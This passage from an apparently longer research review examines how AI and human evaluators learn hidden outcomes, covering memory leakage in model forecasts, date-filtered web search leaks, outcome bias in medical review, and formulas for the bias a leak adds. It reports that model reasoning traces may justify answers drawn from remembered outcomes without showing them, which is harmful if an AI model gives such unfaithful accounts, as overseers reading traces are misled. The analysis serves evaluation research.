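The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. (The researchers label these two averages as results with the instruction in place, but they fit the results without it better, since the gaps reported with the instruction average about 0.07.)

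The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes thoroughly. If so, the instruction works least well on the outcomes a model is most likely to remember.

Three of the nine models were trained to reason at length before answering. With the instruction, their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Such small differences between such small groups are weak evidence that reasoning training makes forgetting harder, but the training clearly didn't eliminate the gap.

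Reading the traces would not have revealed the leakage either. The researchers had GPT-4o check each trace for mentions of anything from after 2022, and it found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36, so the check seems reliable for explicit references. But a trace can justify an answer the model had already chosen, and a remembered outcome can affect the model's probability without appearing in the trace.

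A single answer usually can't show whether a model used an outcome that was meant to be hidden from it, so the case for leakage rests on averages across many answers. The leak was obvious when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, because its reasoning cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that were also meant to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that this reasoning was made to fit a leaked outcome, but a good forecaster in 2022 might have given the same number for the same reason.

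### Were the newer questions just harder?

The averages would mean little if the newer questions were harder. To account for this, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, whose answers became known in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, so it had to forecast the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a later cutoff and had probably seen them. Even when instructed to forget, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions from after both cutoffs, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it wasn't simply the better forecaster.

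The paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as January 2025 in this comparison and December 2024 elsewhere. If December is right, the model may have missed the last few answers, which would make the measured gap too small. Questions from late 2024 fall between the earliest and latest of the nine cutoffs, so they belonged in neither group by the paper's own rule. The paper doesn't report how many there were. It also presents a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025 as unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the question had an answer before the end of that model's stated cutoff month. These problems make the exact figures less trustworthy, but they don't explain why one model did so much better than another on identical questions.

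Human forecasters provide a second check. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. That difference of 0.011 is far smaller than the gap the models showed even with the instruction.

### Knowing what an ignorant person would say

Some earlier results are more encouraging. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as though their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about something that changed later, such as who the US president was, and 70% of the time on words whose meaning had changed. But the rate fell to 19.2% when the later event only affected the answer indirectly. For example, with a 2018 cutoff, the expected year for the Tokyo Olympics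 is 2020, but models often answered 2021, the year the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them.

Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with 12% to 20% for two models without reasoning training. A difference in tasks may explain why this looks like the opposite of what Li, Wang and colleagues found. A model that remembers the postponed Olympics can work out that someone unaware of the delay would say 2020, so its memory helps it pretend not to know. When asked whether a war will end, the model can't work out a definite answer this way. It has to choose a probability, and it can't easily tell how much of its confidence comes from knowing what happened.

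Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their supposed cutoff and then recall a few relevant facts with dates before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Telling it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because its reasoning brought in later events.

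In a simpler test, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with a supposed cutoff zero to nine years before each one. The correct answer was always no. The model got 72% right with the basic instruction and about 90% with the two extra steps. So it still revealed knowledge of roughly one event in ten, even though the question named the event and the right answer never changed. An evaluator judging a past decision would have a harder task, because the file would not identify which memories to suppress.

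All of these tests measure forecasts or factual answers. They show that remembered outcomes affect what a model writes, but not how much those outcomes would raise or lower the score it gives a decision.

### Searching an old version of the web

An evaluator that can search the web may find an outcome that wasn't in its training data. Researchers usually try to prevent this by restricting the search to pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 settled Metaculus questions. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google, using its date filter to exclude anything published after the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A model then rated how much information from after the question opened each page contained.

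| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing information from after the date limit | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggested or gave the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The later information got past the filters in four ways:

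- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article about nuclear deterrence had no later information in its text, but a list of related articles mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as the year of its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
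- **Omissions.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions that opened in 2025, after its cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any search results and 0.242 when it read only clean pages. With the pages that strongly suggested or gave the answer, about five per question, the score improved to 0.108 (the abstract gives 0.10). In this test, nearly all the benefit of searching came from leaks.

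A leaky search probably has a smaller effect in typical use, because each of the 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read the leaky pages on their own instead of mixed in with dozens of clean ones. But the risk is greater for older decisions, because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the date limit was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

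Cleaning up the pages would not remove every leak, because later events have influenced how the search engine ranks results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, pages about American politics ranked highly, although few people associated the date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 ranked pages about the city's Institute of Virology highly. An evaluator could infer from such results that something important happened there, even if every page dated from before the cutoff.

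Deleting suspicious pages can also distort the test. An article that was later updated may originally have made the wrong outcome look likely. If a filter removes the article, the forecaster never sees the misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have had to deal with, and so appears more skilled than it is.

The choice of cases can also reveal outcomes, even to an evaluator that has no search access and no memory of the events. Paleka and colleagues found that when researchers used news reports to write questions about past events, even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset. In one of their examples, a company shuts down early in 2025 and journalists then write less about it, so someone who generates questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year. A model asked about another company's revenue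 in that period can infer that the company probably survived. An AI evaluator that reviews old investment decisions would have the same clue if its cases came from companies still in the news.

### Predicting results that a model has never seen

A model may also guess an outcome correctly because it is good at predicting. The best-known evidence is the BrainBench benchmark in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. The researchers took 200 abstracts published in 2023 and changed the results in a copy of each, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases". They tested 171 neuroscientists and 15 models on which version was real. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on a given abstract were right 66.2% of the time.

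The researchers checked in several ways whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A statistical test that flagged the Gettysburg Address as memorised found no sign that the abstracts had been. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though they would have if preprints had been in their training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it too beat the experts. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain the models' success.

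It is harder to tell how much of the models' success was legitimate prediction. Authors normally write an abstract after they know the results, so the opening sentences may contain clues like those that give away a masked paper. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between the two versions, which shows that they had been using the background and methods. They could have been using knowledge about the brain or cues in how the authors framed the study. Telling these apart would require descriptions that the authors wrote before they had any data, such as registered reports.

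Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A model read two separately written descriptions of AI research ideas, with no results in either, and predicted which idea had done better in experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 that could search earlier papers and had extra training on 6,000 past comparisons was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even when it could search.

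Wen and colleagues describe this 52% score as no better than random guessing, which understates it. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and the researchers marked it wrong if its answers disagreed, so tossing a coin each time would have scored 25%. The models' score may partly reflect real skill and partly just consistency.

The researchers also recruited 25 specialists and had five of them judge each of 45 comparisons. The majority was right on 22 and the system on 29. The system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, where it could not have remembered the outcomes, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

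These descriptions may also have leaked the outcome. Another model wrote them from the finished papers and was told not to mention any results, but that instruction doesn't remove tone or emphasis. Wen and colleagues checked for 289 features that might have given the winner away, such as more specialised detail. On average, the system was right on 81% of the comparisons where a feature pointed to the winner and 69% of those where it pointed to the loser. So it may have relied on such features a little, but most of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

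If these results hold up, an AI evaluator could be much better than a human at guessing hidden outcomes without any leaked information, especially after training on past results. A reviewer who can predict what a masked paper found is not well blinded, even if the authors removed every clue.

### Separating memory, prediction and leakage

A leakage probe can separate the three if the researcher runs it on both old and new cases. Here is an invented example in which a model guesses whether medical decisions turned out well:

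| Type of case | File stops at the decision | Full file, with the outcome redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ended after the model's cutoff | 60% correct | 70% correct |
| Ended before the model's cutoff | 80% correct | 84% correct |

The 60% accuracy comes from legitimate prediction, and leakage from the redacted files adds ten percentage points. On older cases, the evaluator's memory adds 20 points to the accuracy from the same kind of file. Memory also hides part of the leak on those cases, so it appears to be four points instead of ten. Researchers should therefore measure leaks on new cases, even if they plan to use the evaluator on old ones.

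The comparison assumes that the old and new cases are equally hard to predict. Human forecasts can test this, as they did for the Metaculus questions. A second model with a different cutoff can also test it, because its accuracy should drop at a different date.

Keeping the outcome from an AI evaluator also requires cases that are definitely new to the model, and a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee this. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only cases that ended after the model's release. Outcomes from after the release can still reach the model if the developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. The reported instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

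### Keeping the outcome out

The surest remedy is to turn off live search and use only cases that ended after the model's training. This rules out most historical decisions, and fewer cases qualify as developers release models with later training cutoffs. When the evaluator needs search, El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored copies of web pages from before the decision. They didn't test this, and a modern search engine could still rank those pages by their later importance. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching the stored pages with a simple word-matching system or an older model, although the results may be worse.

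Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the decision. BrainBench's small model shows that this can work in a single field when the researchers control the training data. The resulting evaluator may be weaker, however. When Wen and colleagues gave their extra training to GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, it reached only 54%. They suspect that both its weaker reasoning and its older knowledge held it back. A developer would also have to date the training text correctly, and a web page dated 2020 can mention events from 2023.

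Anonymising a case by changing its names, dates and places should help when the model would otherwise recognise it by name, but it won't help much if the facts themselves are distinctive. A file about engineers who warn against launching a rocket on an unusually cold morning will remind many readers of Challenger, even if the rocket is renamed. An editor could disguise the weather, but then the evaluator would be judging a different decision. An editor can test the disguise by asking a model to name the original case, or by checking whether the model's accuracy on disguised old cases falls to its accuracy on new ones. In the example above, that would be a drop from 80% to 60%.

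Sometimes the outcome is in the conversation because a user mentioned it or a search returned it. Telling the model to ignore it is unreliable. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described everyday situations to models and asked how likely various consequences were. In other runs, Jhang revealed what had happened and told the models to ignore it. For four recent configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, estimates were slightly lower on average when the outcome was revealed. Hindsight bias would have raised them. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause, and the planned test was for an upward shift.

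Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a better method in tests with information other than outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's blind answer, given when the file mentioned neither. Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know the race and gender reduced some of the favouritism between groups, but it left the answers much further from the blind ones than giving no instruction did.

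The model's decisions were closer to the blind ones when a fresh copy, which had never seen the hidden details, judged the redacted file and the original was shown its answer than with any of the instructions. The original usually adopted the copy's answer. Models did this less well on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of the descriptions it sent still contained gendered pronouns.

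The original could also overrule the copy. In a separate test on disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. It would be safer for the researcher to do the redaction, check it, and use the copy's verdict directly.

Christian and Mazor didn't test the method on outcomes. It should work if the outcome appears only in the conversation and the redacted file contains no clues to it. But a fresh copy of the model has the same training as the original, so it would still have learned what happened to Challenger.

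## Does partial blinding still help, and which precautions work?

Imperfect blinding is still worth doing, because an evaluator who can sometimes guess the outcome, without being sure, should be less biased than one who knows it. The reduction in bias depends on how much knowing the outcome would change the evaluator's judgement and how much the leak improves the guesses.

### How far a known outcome moves judgement

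Much of the evidence comes from doctors judging other doctors. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. Because the patient came to harm in both versions, the difference in ratings between a harmed patient and an unharmed one could be larger.

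Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that learned no outcome. They gave 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four cases, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The table shows the share of physicians who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

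| Case | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

For abdominal pain, where the care was good, hiding a bad outcome nearly doubled the share of physicians who approved of it. For chest pain, where the care was poor, hiding a bad outcome made little difference, but revealing a good outcome tripled the share who approved. So blinding can keep doctors from being blamed for bad outcomes after good care, or approved of for poor care because the patient happened to do well.

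In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome had no detectable effect. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be stronger when the care is worse. One case can't establish that, but it is plausible that reviewers have trouble finding fault with excellent care even when they know the patient did badly.

In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz slipped a fake abstract into the submissions to a 2015 psychology conference they were organising. Each of 127 reviewers saw a version with either a significant or a non-significant result, and the significant version scored roughly one point out of ten higher (p = 0.039). This is about the same as the one-point difference in the marks Rotterdam supervisors gave trainee doctors.

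In *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger who was the conference's keynote speaker, gives two reasons for caution. The abstracts were limited to 300 words, so reviewers had little to judge except the result, which may have enlarged the effect. But the conference attracted people who knew about publication bias, which may have reduced it. Earlier experiments at a psychology journal and a medical journal generally found larger effects.

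AI judges also seem to miss bad reasoning more often when it reaches the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested three models trained to score each step of a solution, and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Their success rates at spotting flawed reasoning were 69.5% to 93.8% when the answer was wrong, but 41.6% to 67.8% when it was right.

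Some of that drop may come from differences in the kinds of flaw. Among solutions with right answers, the judges caught 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the solutions with missing reasoning. A missing step is hard to notice whether the answer is right or wrong. To isolate the effect of the answer, a study would need to test the same flaw with both a right answer and a wrong one.

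Judges do react when the reasoning is absurd. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models of Jev's type, called typed decision models, and seven ordinary language models. One test used 500 pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions. An AI model had rewritten the better answer in each pair to make its reasoning nonsense while keeping its conclusion. One rewrite based the price of a pen on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The typical typed decision model's probability for the rewritten answer fell by 0.83, so these models clearly didn't look only at the conclusion. But both answers in each pair had correct conclusions, which gave the judges no reason to favour the nonsense, and real mistakes are harder to see.

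*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents solutions to olympiad maths problems that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and argues that training models only on final answers hides such flaws.

### Estimating the bias that a leak adds

These effects make it possible to estimate the harm from a partial leak. Suppose that an evaluator who believes the outcome was good gives a score d points higher than one who believes it was bad, and that evaluators guess correctly with probability a. In cases that ended well, a share a of the evaluators believe that the outcome was good. In cases that ended badly, a share 1 − a wrongly believe it. The difference between those shares is 2a − 1, so the average scores differ by:

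d × (2a − 1)

If evaluators who have only decision-time information guess correctly with probability b, the guess baseline, their scores would differ by d × (2b − 1) without any leak. The leak therefore adds:

2d × (a − b)

With d = 1, a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the gap is 0.4 points with the leak and 0.2 without it. If the evaluators knew the outcome, the gap would be 1 point. Perfect blinding would remove 0.8 points of that gap, and leaky blinding removes 0.6, or three quarters of the avoidable bias. These gaps exclude any real difference in quality between the decisions that turned out well and those that didn't.

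The accuracies a and b must each be the average of the accuracy on good outcomes and the accuracy on bad ones, which matters when one outcome is more common. In the Danish breech audit, the majority's accuracy was 91% for survivors and 42% for deaths, an average of 67%, while someone who always guessed "survived" would average 50%, so the gap is 0.33d. Using overall accuracy (74% against 66%) would give about half that. The audit had no guess baseline, so some or all of that gap may not come from a leak.

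Researchers who have already calculated Bang indices can find the gap that the guesses produce by multiplying half the sum of the two indices by d. This assumes that people who answer "don't know" give a score midway between the scores they would give under each belief. For the invented journal with indices of 0.30 and −0.20, the gap would be 0.05 points when d = 1.

### Uncertain guesses do less harm

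The formula assumes that evaluators are certain of their guesses, but they usually have doubts, which should shrink the effect. Suppose that evaluators who are right 70% of the time are also 70% confident in each guess, and that their scores move in proportion to their confidence. An evaluator who is 70% sure of a good outcome then gives a score only 0.4d higher than one who is 70% sure of a bad outcome. The gap with the leak falls from 0.4 points to 0.16, and the baseline gap, with 60% confidence, falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The leak therefore adds 0.12 points instead of 0.2.

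Plaum and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether scores do move in proportion to belief. If they do, physicians who learned no outcome should fall between the other two groups, and closer to the "good outcome" group when a bad outcome seemed unlikely. Those physicians put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% for abdominal pain, so the share who approved of the care should be:

0.85 × 88% + 0.15 × 44% = 81%

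The actual share was 84%. For trauma, the estimated chance was 32%, the predicted share was 32% and the actual share was 31%. For chest pain, the estimated chance was 49%, the predicted share was 15% and the actual share was 8%. All three predictions lie within the confidence intervals, but the intervals are wide because only about a third of the physicians saw each version. The fit could also be partly a coincidence, since a physician who ignored the outcome completely might have given the same ratings.

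Lukassen and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of cue, a sentence added to some prompts claiming that most people preferred the worse of two answers. Every typed decision model was swayed more by a claimed majority of 90% than by a claimed majority of 60%.

Accuracy alone can therefore be a poor measure of the harm. If 40% of the files give the outcome away and the rest reveal nothing, evaluators will still be right 70% of the time (40% from knowledge and 30% from luck). But the gap between good and bad outcomes will be 0.4 points instead of 0.16, because the evaluators are certain about the files that leak. An editor with limited time should fix files that reveal the outcome before files that only hint at it.

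The Brier score takes this into account. When good and bad outcomes are equally common and evaluators' confidence matches their accuracy, the leak adds:

4d × (Brier score from decision-time files − Brier score from redacted files)

Evaluators who are 60% confident and right 60% of the time have a Brier score of 0.24, and those at 70% have a score of 0.21, so the leak again adds 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 to the bias. When 40% of the files leak completely, the score is 0.15 and the leak adds 0.36. A researcher can use both Brier scores from a leakage probe to forecast the bias before any evaluator opens a file, provided that the evaluators guess about as well as the probe.

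Whether 0.12 points matters depends on how the scores are used. It would hardly change one reviewer's advice on a strong paper, but it could move a doctor across a pass mark or reorder a close ranking. Small cues mostly change close decisions. Lukassen and colleagues found that, across most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. They also point out that a cue that never reverses a verdict can still distort training if developers use the probability as a reward.

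Wrong guesses narrow the average gap in scores between good and bad outcomes, but they are no fairer than correct guesses to the people being scored. If a reviewer wrongly guesses that a recovered patient died, the doctor gets a lower score than the decision deserves.

### What happens when evaluators can't see something

The clearest evidence that partial blinding changes scores comes from a neuroscience conference that Uchida studied, where two reviewers of each submission saw the authors' names and two didn't. Although some reviewers could still identify the authors, hiding the names significantly narrowed the score gaps between students and other authors and between institutions of different rank. It had no significant effect on gender gaps. Submissions chosen with and without names were of similar quality, judging by citations and publication five years later.

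In another study, hiding information changed little. An American team had adjudicators classify 116 suspected cardiovascular events without knowing the patients' race or where they lived. At least three months later, adjudicators classified the same events with that information. The two sets of verdicts agreed well, with kappa values between 0.74 and 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But race and location have little to do with whether someone had a heart attack, and evaluators are much more tempted to use an outcome as evidence about a decision.

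More relevant evidence comes from a survey in which primary care physicians and specialists read short accounts of malpractice cases and said whether the patient should have gone to a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms altered their answers substantially, but changing how the patient fared had little effect, possibly because the physicians were deciding what to do with a patient rather than judging a colleague's work. If so, asking an evaluator "What should happen next?" might produce less outcome bias than asking "How good was this decision?"

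Blinding probably matters less for factual questions, which leave less room for interpretation. In one trial reviewed in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, doctors at the trial sites and central adjudicators agreed on 88% of causes of death. In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Judging the quality of a decision is more like judging whether a treatment caused an adverse event.

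Even a large bias among evaluators may not change the final decisions much. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023) found that journal reviewers gave better recommendations to papers with statistically significant results. But editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, and peer review as a whole had little effect on the distribution of test statistics. The suspicious cluster of results was already there when the papers were submitted, so blinding the reviewers couldn't have removed it.

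### Precautions and the channels they close

An evaluator can learn the outcome from a direct statement, traces of later events, how the case was selected, or their own knowledge. Most precautions block only some of these sources, and none suits every situation.

| Precaution | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the decision before the result exists | Statements, traces, selection and prior knowledge | Legitimate prediction |
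| Freeze the record at the time of the decision | Statements and traces of later events | Selection and prior knowledge |
| Have someone other than the evaluator redact the file | Statements and the traces that the redactor recognises | Subtle traces, selection and prior knowledge |
| Put every case into a fixed template | Traces in layout, length and tone | Traces in the choice of content |
| Mix in cases that ended well | Selection | Clues in the files and prior knowledge |

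**Scoring before the result exists** is the strongest precaution, but only if the score can't be changed afterwards. A supervisor who can edit the mark on a trainee's diagnosis after learning the result is no longer blind. This precaution can't be used for old cases, whose results already exist, and some outcomes take years to arrive. An AI evaluator gets nearly the same protection if the case ended after the model was trained and the model is barred from live search.

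**Freezing the record** before the outcome is the next best option. In Plaum and colleagues' study, physicians judged the care in an abdominal pain case almost as favourably when the case had no ending as when the patient recovered. The cases were short and the researchers controlled every word, so a hospital that freezes real charts may get a smaller benefit. The freeze also has to happen automatically, because if staff choose which notes to save after a patient dies, their choice can reveal the death.

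**A separate redactor** keeps the evaluator from seeing the raw file, but it is hard to decide whether the redactor should know the outcome. A redactor who knows it can recognise a late note about arm pain as a clue, but may unconsciously keep the details that fit the ending. One who doesn't know it avoids this bias but may miss the clue. A sensible compromise is to have one person who knows the outcome make the cuts, then ask a second person, who doesn't know it, to guess the outcome from the redacted file. PSNet, the American patient-safety site, has published advice to withhold the outcome and have an independent panel make a structured assessment of the care. This is a recommendation rather than a test, and no published experiment seems to have compared redactors who know the outcome with those who don't.

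**Fixed templates** have some of the best evidence, which comes from the stricter summaries in the British prostate cancer trial. They could also reduce the influence of tone, which has a strong effect on AI judges. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or frightened tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which could explain some of the drop.

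**Mixing in good outcomes** only works if the outcomes are hidden. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' experiment each saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly, and they still gave higher marks to those that ended well. When the outcomes are hidden, mixing the cases stops evaluators from assuming that every case ended badly. It can also uncover poor decisions that happened to turn out well. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* recommends that surgeons review good results alongside complications and ask whether they were right for the right reasons. This is sound advice, but a surgeon who knows that the patient recovered may be too easily satisfied with the answer.

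### Precautions that rely on the evaluator

Reflection, instructions and experience are easier to arrange than any of these, but the evidence for them is weak. Van Sassen and colleagues asked the supervisors to mark each trainee again after writing feedback on what had gone well and badly. The marks didn't change significantly, perhaps because the supervisors still had the outcome in mind.

Telling evaluators to ignore something often fails too. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the order of the two answers, yet all eight typed decision models changed some verdicts when the answers were swapped. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results removes that bias by construction. People may have the same difficulty with outcomes, since Baron and Hershey's subjects let results affect their ratings even though they thought they shouldn't.

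Using a panel of senior reviewers does not remove the need to hide the result. Aiyer and colleagues mention research that suggests outcome bias weakens with seniority, but years of experience made no difference in Plaum and colleagues' study, and the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study had practised as specialists for 19.5 years on average.

### Adjusting scores for what evaluators guessed

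Throwing out the scores of evaluators who guessed the outcome correctly can create a bias where there was none, because evaluators often base their guesses on what they think of the decision.

Suppose 100 reviewers judge decisions that turned out well, another 100 judge equally good decisions that turned out badly, and no outcomes leak. In each group, 60 reviewers like the decision, give it 8 and guess that it turned out well. The other 40 dislike it, give it 5 and guess that it turned out badly. Both groups average 6.8, as they should.

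Now the researcher discards the scores of reviewers who guessed correctly. In the first group, this removes the 60 reviewers who liked the decision and leaves an average of 5. In the second, it removes the 40 who disliked it and leaves an average of 8. Decisions that turned out badly now appear three points better. Keeping only the correct guessers would produce the opposite error, making decisions that turned out well appear three points better.

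Comparing reviewers who made the same guess is safer. Those who guessed "turned out well" gave 8 in both groups, and those who guessed "turned out badly" gave 5 in both, so the false gap disappears. But this comparison can also hide some of a real difference. If the decisions that turned out well really were better, more reviewers would like them and guess that they turned out well, so comparing only reviewers with the same guess would remove part of the difference in scores that comes from quality. Restricting the analysis to reviewers who answered "don't know" has a similar problem, because they probably had the more ambiguous cases.

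The guesses are therefore more useful for estimating the bias than for correcting individual scores. A researcher could report all the scores, estimate the gap that the leak might have added, and check whether the conclusions still hold if the leak did add that much.

A more direct method, which doesn't rely on guesses, is to randomly assign evaluators to score either the redacted files or files that stop at the decision, then compare the gap in scores between good and bad outcomes in the two groups. Any extra gap in the redacted files comes from the material after the decision. Some of that extra gap could be legitimate, for example if a later note records something the doctor knew at the time.

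The drawback is that this requires many scores. If scores typically vary by about 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting an extra gap of 0.2 points would require about 1,760 scores for each combination of file type and outcome, or roughly 7,000 in total. A panel of surgeons could not realistically produce that many, but an AI judge easily could. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 7,000 judgements by a typed decision model would cost between about 14 cents and $1.40, or more for long case files. The result would apply only to that judge, since a model and a surgeon may react to different clues.
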